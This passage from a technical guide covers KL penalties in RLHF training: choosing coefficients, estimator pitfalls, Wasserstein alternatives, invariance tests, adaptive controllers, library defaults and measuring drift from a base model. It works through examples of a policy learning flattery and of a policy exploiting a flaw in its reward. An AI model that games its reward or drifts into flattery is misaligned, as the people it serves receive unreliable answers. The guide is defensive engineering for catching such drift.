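These answers rule out some penalties. A KL penalty on the training essays does not constrain the model's behavior on eulogies, and a penalty over token sequences penalizes new wording as well as new verdicts.

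### From a requirement to a formula

| What the team wants | Comparison that fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common behaviour survives | KL(π_ref‖π) on prompts where it matters | Weak against new behaviour |
| New behaviour stays rare | KL(π‖π_ref), with a limit on the total per reply | A one-in-a-million action can reach 1% for 0.08 nats |
| No reply becomes much more likely | Chi-squared, or a cap on π/π_ref | Also holds back rare correct answers |
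| One named trait stays fixed | A score for that trait | Every other trait can change |
| Verdicts stay fixed, wording is free | KL divergence over groups of replies with the same verdict | Someone must define the groups |

If the team chooses KL(π‖π_ref) and trains on fresh samples, using k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss gives the right gradient, but using k1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero.

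To choose β, the team can estimate the largest reward advantage Δ an unwanted reply might have and set the largest factor k by which its odds may grow. The optimal policy multiplies the odds by exp(Δ/β), so β must be at least Δ/log k. If Δ = 1 and a one-in-a-million reply must stay below one in a thousand, k is 1,000 and β must be at least 0.145. The same β also limits good replies, so a correct answer that the base model produces once in a thousand attempts would reach only 50%.

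The reward in this formula is the one the optimizer receives, which may differ from the one the team wrote. By default, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of replies to the same prompt. If one reply in a group of eight passes, this scaling increases a gap of 1 between pass and fail to about 3. The trainer adds the penalty to the loss without scaling it, so for that group the penalty is only about a third as strong relative to the reward. Setting `scale_rewards=False` turns the scaling off.

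### Distances that take account of meaning

KL divergence ignores what the outcomes mean. Suppose the base model answers a question with "yes" 80% of the time, "sure" 10% and "no" 10%. Moving most of the probability from "yes" to "sure" gives the same KL divergence as moving it to "no".

Wasserstein distance can distinguish these changes. It is the smallest possible total of p × d over the moves that turn one distribution into the other, where each move shifts probability p over a distance d. Someone has to choose the distances between answers. In the table's first set of distances, "sure" is 0.1 from "yes", and "no" is 1 from both. In the second, "no" is 0.3 from "yes" and "sure" is 0.6 from "yes".

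| New policy (yes, sure, no) | KL(π‖π_ref), in nats | Wasserstein, first distances | Wasserstein, second distances | KL after merging "yes" and "sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 1.46 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 1.46 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 1.36 |

With the second distances, reversing the answer incurs a smaller penalty than rewording it. Distances used in practice can have the same fault because developers usually take them from embeddings, the vectors that a network uses to represent tokens. Words that occur in similar contexts, as opposites such as "yes" and "no" often do, tend to have similar embeddings.

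Embeddings are also coordinates, so two base models that behave identically can have different ones and give different Wasserstein penalties.

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) replaces the KL penalty in RLHF with a Wasserstein penalty on each next-token distribution. The penalty measures the distance between tokens as the Euclidean distance between their embeddings in the reference model. Exact Wasserstein distance is too slow to compute over a full vocabulary, so the method adds an entropy term that allows a fast iterative solution. Each training step took 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty.

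With 2 billion weights, GPT-4 preferred the model trained with the new penalty to a KL-penalised one in 61% of summarisation comparisons and 62% of dialogue comparisons, over five rounds of 50 prompts. With 7 billion weights, it preferred the model trained with the new penalty in 53% of summarisation comparisons. These comparisons measure quality, so they don't establish that the new penalty preserved more of the reference model's behaviour.

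The evidence that the Wasserstein penalty tracks meaning is modest. Na and colleagues compared both penalties with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. On dialogue, the correlation was 0.17 for the Wasserstein penalty and 0.02 for KL. On summarisation, it was 0.22 and 0.17. The two penalties also mostly rose and fell together during training, with a correlation of 0.92.

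A penalty based on the distance between tokens can miss a change in a sentence's meaning, such as when an added "not" reverses it. The penalty would also be very small for swaps like those in the Qwen team's experiments, where decisive tokens often looked interchangeable with the ones they replaced.

Wasserstein distance also doesn't penalize actions more heavily when the base model rarely takes them. Suppose "no" earns a reward of 1, the other answers earn 0, and "no" is at distance 1 from both. If β = 0.9, moving probability to "no" adds more reward than penalty, so the optimal policy always answers "no". If β = 1.1, the optimal policy is the base model. Both results hold whether the base model said "no" 10% of the time or once in a million. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.9, "no" would rise from 10% to about 25%, or from one in a million to about three in a million. If every pair of answers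 is at distance 1, Wasserstein distance equals total variation, which Cohen and colleagues found unsuitable for the same reason.

The approximations that make the method fast have side effects. The code keeps the 128 most likely tokens under each policy, adds the sampled token and pools the rest, so it can miss changes among unlikely tokens. The entropy term also shifts the minimum penalty away from the reference model. With the first set of distances and the entropy setting λ = 10, the penalty is lowest for a policy that answers "yes" 61% of the time, "sure" 29% and "no" 10%. At λ = 100, the default of Na and colleagues, the shift in this example is negligible. Cutting the number of iterations from ten to five also lowered their method's win rate against KL on summarisation from 61% to 33%.

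KL divergence over full replies is a better basis for a safety requirement than a semantic distance, because a small KL value limits the change in anything that a reader or a program computes from the replies. A semantic distance does not guarantee this, but it can help distinguish rewording from real change when the KL value is large. If only the verdict matters, grouping replies by verdict is easier to check than a distance between tens of thousands of tokens.

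### When coordinates carry information

The argument for an invariant penalty is that engineers choose units, weight scales and token boundaries for convenience, and changing them shouldn't weaken a safeguard. Dependence on these choices is also easy to overlook because it causes no trouble until someone converts the model or the data.

Some coordinates measure physical quantities that a developer may want to limit. In an electric motor, the heat in the windings grows roughly with the square of the torque. Suppose a base policy commands a torque of 1 newton-metre, with Gaussian noise of 0.1. Raising the mean to 2 quadruples the heat, while lowering it to 0 removes nearly all of it. KL(π‖π_ref) is 50 nats for either change, and would be 0.5 nats if the noise were 1. A developer who cares about overheating needs a penalty on torque. KL is invariant to parameterization, but it would be a poor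 substitute because it doesn't distinguish a change that adds heat from one that removes it.

The two positions are compatible if the developer specifies the physical quantity being penalized. A penalty on the square of the command grows a millionfold when the command's units change from newton-metres to millinewton-metres, whereas a penalty on heat in joules stays the same because the formula that converts the command to heat changes with the units. Kristiadi and colleagues give the same rule for metrics on weights. A sensible design for the motor would have one term for heat and another for departures from the base policy, each with its own coefficient.

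### Invariance tests

The team can test the penalty code by changing how a model is described while keeping its behaviour fixed, and checking that the penalty stays the same. In the last row of the table, the penalty should change because temperature changes the model's behaviour. That row uses the earlier example, in which the base model is frank 60% of the time and the trained model 40%.

| Change | Correct KL(π‖π_ref) | Entropy | Likely fault if KL differs |
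|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale weights, keeping the function | Same | Same | The code compares internal values instead of outputs |
| Convert actions from metres to millimetres | Same | Rises 6.9 nats per action dimension | The code converts only one density |
| Split an action with probability ½ into two equal copies, in both models | Same | Rises 0.35 nats | The reference treats each copy as a new action |
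| Turn replies into text and back into tokens | Same | Same | The token boundaries have moved |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 in both models | Rises from 0.081 to 0.312 | Falls from 0.67 to 0.62 | The penalty ignores the sampler's settings |

A penalty on weights will fail the first test but may still be useful, as Luo and colleagues' results suggest. A team that uses one should record the scale of the weights along with β and avoid converting the model between runs. An entropy bonus fails the duplication test even when divided by its range.

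A penalty that passes the first test can still train two settings of the same function differently. In the two-weight network from earlier, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and the same KL penalty. A step of plain gradient descent changes the function in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first setting and 100.01 for the second. The penalty would therefore pull the second model back about fifty times as far in one small step.

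The log-ratio can also be checked before training, when the policy and the reference model are identical. It should be zero at every token, not just on average. Nonzero values can come from numerical mismatch, from temperature applied to only one model, or from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Hugging Face provides a `disable_dropout` setting to turn dropout off.

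### Positive controls

The penalty's value can be correct even if its gradient is broken, so the team also needs to check that the penalty changes a model during training. As a positive control, the team can start from a policy that has already drifted, remove the reward, set β very high and train. If the penalty works, the policy should return to the reference model.

With the frank and flattering answers, the team could start from a policy that flatters 90% of the time and a reference that flatters 10% of the time. KL(π‖π_ref) starts at 1.76 nats and should fall towards zero. The policy will only drift at random if k1 is in the loss, and will flatter even more if k3 is in the reward.

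Several details can spoil this test:

- Starting from the reference model reveals nothing, because a correct penalty has zero gradient there.
- The starting policy must still give some frank answers. If it always flatters, every sampled reply has the same penalty, and subtracting the group average leaves nothing to learn from.
- If the penalty is in the reward and the code divides rewards by their standard deviation, β cancels. The team should turn this scaling off.
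- The entropy-regularized Wasserstein penalty returns a policy to the blurred version of the reference, not to the reference itself.

The control confirms which way the penalty pulls, but not how strongly. With no competing reward, β has almost no effect under the optimizer AdamW, which divides each gradient by its recent size. A second control should therefore include a reward whose optimum is known. If flattery earns 1 point, frankness earns 0 and β = 0.5, a small model trained with the penalty KL(π‖π_ref) should end up flattering 45% of the time. A result near 58% means the code is penalising KL(π_ref‖π) instead, and a result near 100% means the penalty has no effect.

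A failed run of this kind may look like ordinary instability. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that with k1, the KL estimate fell sharply below zero and the gradient grew until the model collapsed, while both stayed stable with k2. Those models generate text by diffusion, but a negative KL estimate is a useful warning in any language model.

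### Adaptive coefficients

The controller that early RLHF work used to hold the KL divergence near a target adjusts β by this rule, as Lambert gives it:

e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β·(1 + 0.1·e)

Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The method makes runs easier to compare, because they end at similar KL values. In some libraries, a parameter called the horizon sets the speed of adjustment, as in PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*.

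The controller uses the KL estimate to adjust β even when the estimate is poor. If truncated sampling makes the estimate negative, e is −0.2 and β falls by 2% at every update, reaching a thousandth of its original value after 342 updates. The code of RL4LMs, an older library for training language models, follows this rule and has no exception for negative values. The logged KL divergence would appear safely below its target while the penalty shrank toward zero.

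When a policy starts exploiting a flaw in the reward, a working controller raises β to keep the KL divergence near its target, so the extra pressure may be visible only in β. The team should plot β beside the KL divergence and investigate if β keeps moving in one direction.

### Hard limits

A hard limit discards or blocks updates once a distance passes a threshold. Unlike a penalty, it doesn't give way when the reward grows.

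Most hard limits in current training code restrict distance from the policy that generated the samples, not from the base model. Lambert says recent recipes for models that use tools are moving in this direction, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, which mask the gradients of tokens that have drifted too far. When tasks are long and samplers lag behind the trainer, drift from the sampler is the most common reason these runs fail. In his team's agent, instability was absent below five turns and increased beyond ten.

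Even with a limit on the KL divergence of each update, many small steps can add up to a large distance, as they can when developers keep resetting the reference model. Suppose a policy is a normal distribution with fixed variance, and every update shifts its mean in the same direction, so that the KL divergence between the old and new policies is 0.0001 nats. Each update stays within a limit of 0.001 nats, but after 1,000 updates the policy is 100 nats from where it started, because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between the means.

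A limit can also hide the fault that triggers it. When vLLM generates the replies, Hugging Face's default drops any reply whose probability under the training program is more than three times its probability under vLLM. An optional setting drops replies that combine a negative advantage with high KL divergence. If the log averages only the remaining replies, the divergence will look lower than it is. The team should log the share of replies dropped and investigate if it rises.

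### Library settings

Many current libraries apply no KL penalty unless the user asks for one.

- TRL. The GRPO trainer sets `beta` to 0 by default, and then neither loads a reference model nor logs KL divergence. With a nonzero `beta`, it uses k3 in the loss. The option `sync_ref_model` is off by default. When it is on, the trainer replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. After five replacements, the base model makes up only 1% of the mixture. For older samples, `use_bias_correction_kl` multiplies the estimate by an importance weight.
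- verl. KL divergence is off in both the loss and the reward, according to verl's *Config Explanation*. To use k1 in the reward, *A Comedy of Estimators* recommends `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`. In the loss, `mse` selects k2, `low_var_kl` selects k3, and `k3+` reports k3 but follows k2's gradient.
- OpenRLHF. For k1 in the reward, choose `k1` as the estimator and leave the KL loss option off. In the current version, OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* lists these under `--algo.kl`, as `estimator` and `use_loss`.
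- SkyRL. The corresponding settings are `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` and `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`.

Documentation can be inconsistent, so it helps to print the settings at the start of a run. The verl page, for example, gives the default coefficient for the reward penalty as 0.005 in its sample file but 0.001 in its text. It also shows training replies sampled at temperature 1 but validation replies generated greedily. A validation score from that setup is weak evidence of how the model performs for users who get sampled replies.

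Published coefficients vary widely. Swift uses 0.05 by default for PPO, a DeepSeek-R1-style recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses 0.001, and a mathematics recipe from OpenRLHF uses 0.00001. Even at β = 0.05, the optimal policy can multiply a reply's odds by 485 million when the reward gap is 1. Coefficients of 0.001 and below may slow drift during a short run, but they set no practical limit on how far the policy eventually drifts.

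### Measuring drift outside the training loop

The team should use separate code to measure KL divergence from a stored copy of the base model, on a fixed set of prompts that includes some kinds not used in training. *A Comedy of Estimators* made similar measurements at several checkpoints, using both mathematics and biology questions. The code can reduce noise by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using k1 or k3.

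Measuring both directions requires two sets of replies, one from the new policy for KL(π‖π_ref) and one from the base model for KL(π_ref‖π). The arguments are easy to swap in code because PyTorch's `kl_div` takes them in the opposite order to the formula. The example code in Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore passes the reference model's log-probabilities first to get KL(π‖π_ref).

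For each reply, the team should record the total divergence, the average per token and the largest values at single positions. Reading the text around the largest values helps distinguish a new opening phrase from a changed decision. Breaking the numbers down by type of prompt will reveal a change confined to eulogies, which an overall average would dilute.

Behavioural tests are still necessary, but sampling is impractical for finding very rare behaviour. If 300 replies contain no harmful answer, the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million replies, none of them harmful. It takes less computation to write a set of harmful replies in advance and compute their log-probabilities under both models. If a reply's probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, its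 log-probability increases by 2.3 nats, which the team can measure even though the reply is still too rare to appear in most samples. This method covers only the wordings in the set, so the team should also sample replies to unusual prompts, at the temperature users will get.

### Faults, symptoms and tests

| Fault | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The library's default β is 0 | No KL curve in the log | Print the settings at the start of the run |
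| The penalty has no gradient | Ordinary KL values, but raising β changes only the noise | Train a displaced policy with no reward |
| The gradient belongs to KL(π_ref‖π) | Rare new replies become common despite the penalty | Two-answer task with β = 0.5: 58% flattery instead of 45% |
| The sampler truncates and the formula does not | k1 averages below zero, while k3 looks normal | Compute the KL divergence over the full vocabulary |
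| The reference model moves | KL divergence drops at regular intervals | Measure against a stored copy of the base model |
| The code converts only one model's units | KL divergence changes with the units | Convert metres to millimetres |
| The trainer splits text into different tokens | Very large log-ratios at a few tokens | Compare token IDs before and after re-encoding |
| The penalty depends on weight scale | Identical models get different penalties | Rescale the weights without changing the function |
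| A controller switches the penalty off | KL divergence stays below target while β shrinks | Plot β |
| A hard limit discards the drifting replies | KL divergence is steady, but the trainer drops more replies | Measure KL divergence on all replies |
| A semantic distance puts opposites close together | Reversed answers incur a small penalty | List the nearest neighbours of "yes", "safe" and similar words |
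| Drift is confined to a few tokens or prompts | The average KL divergence is low | Check the largest values, and score harmful replies written in advance |
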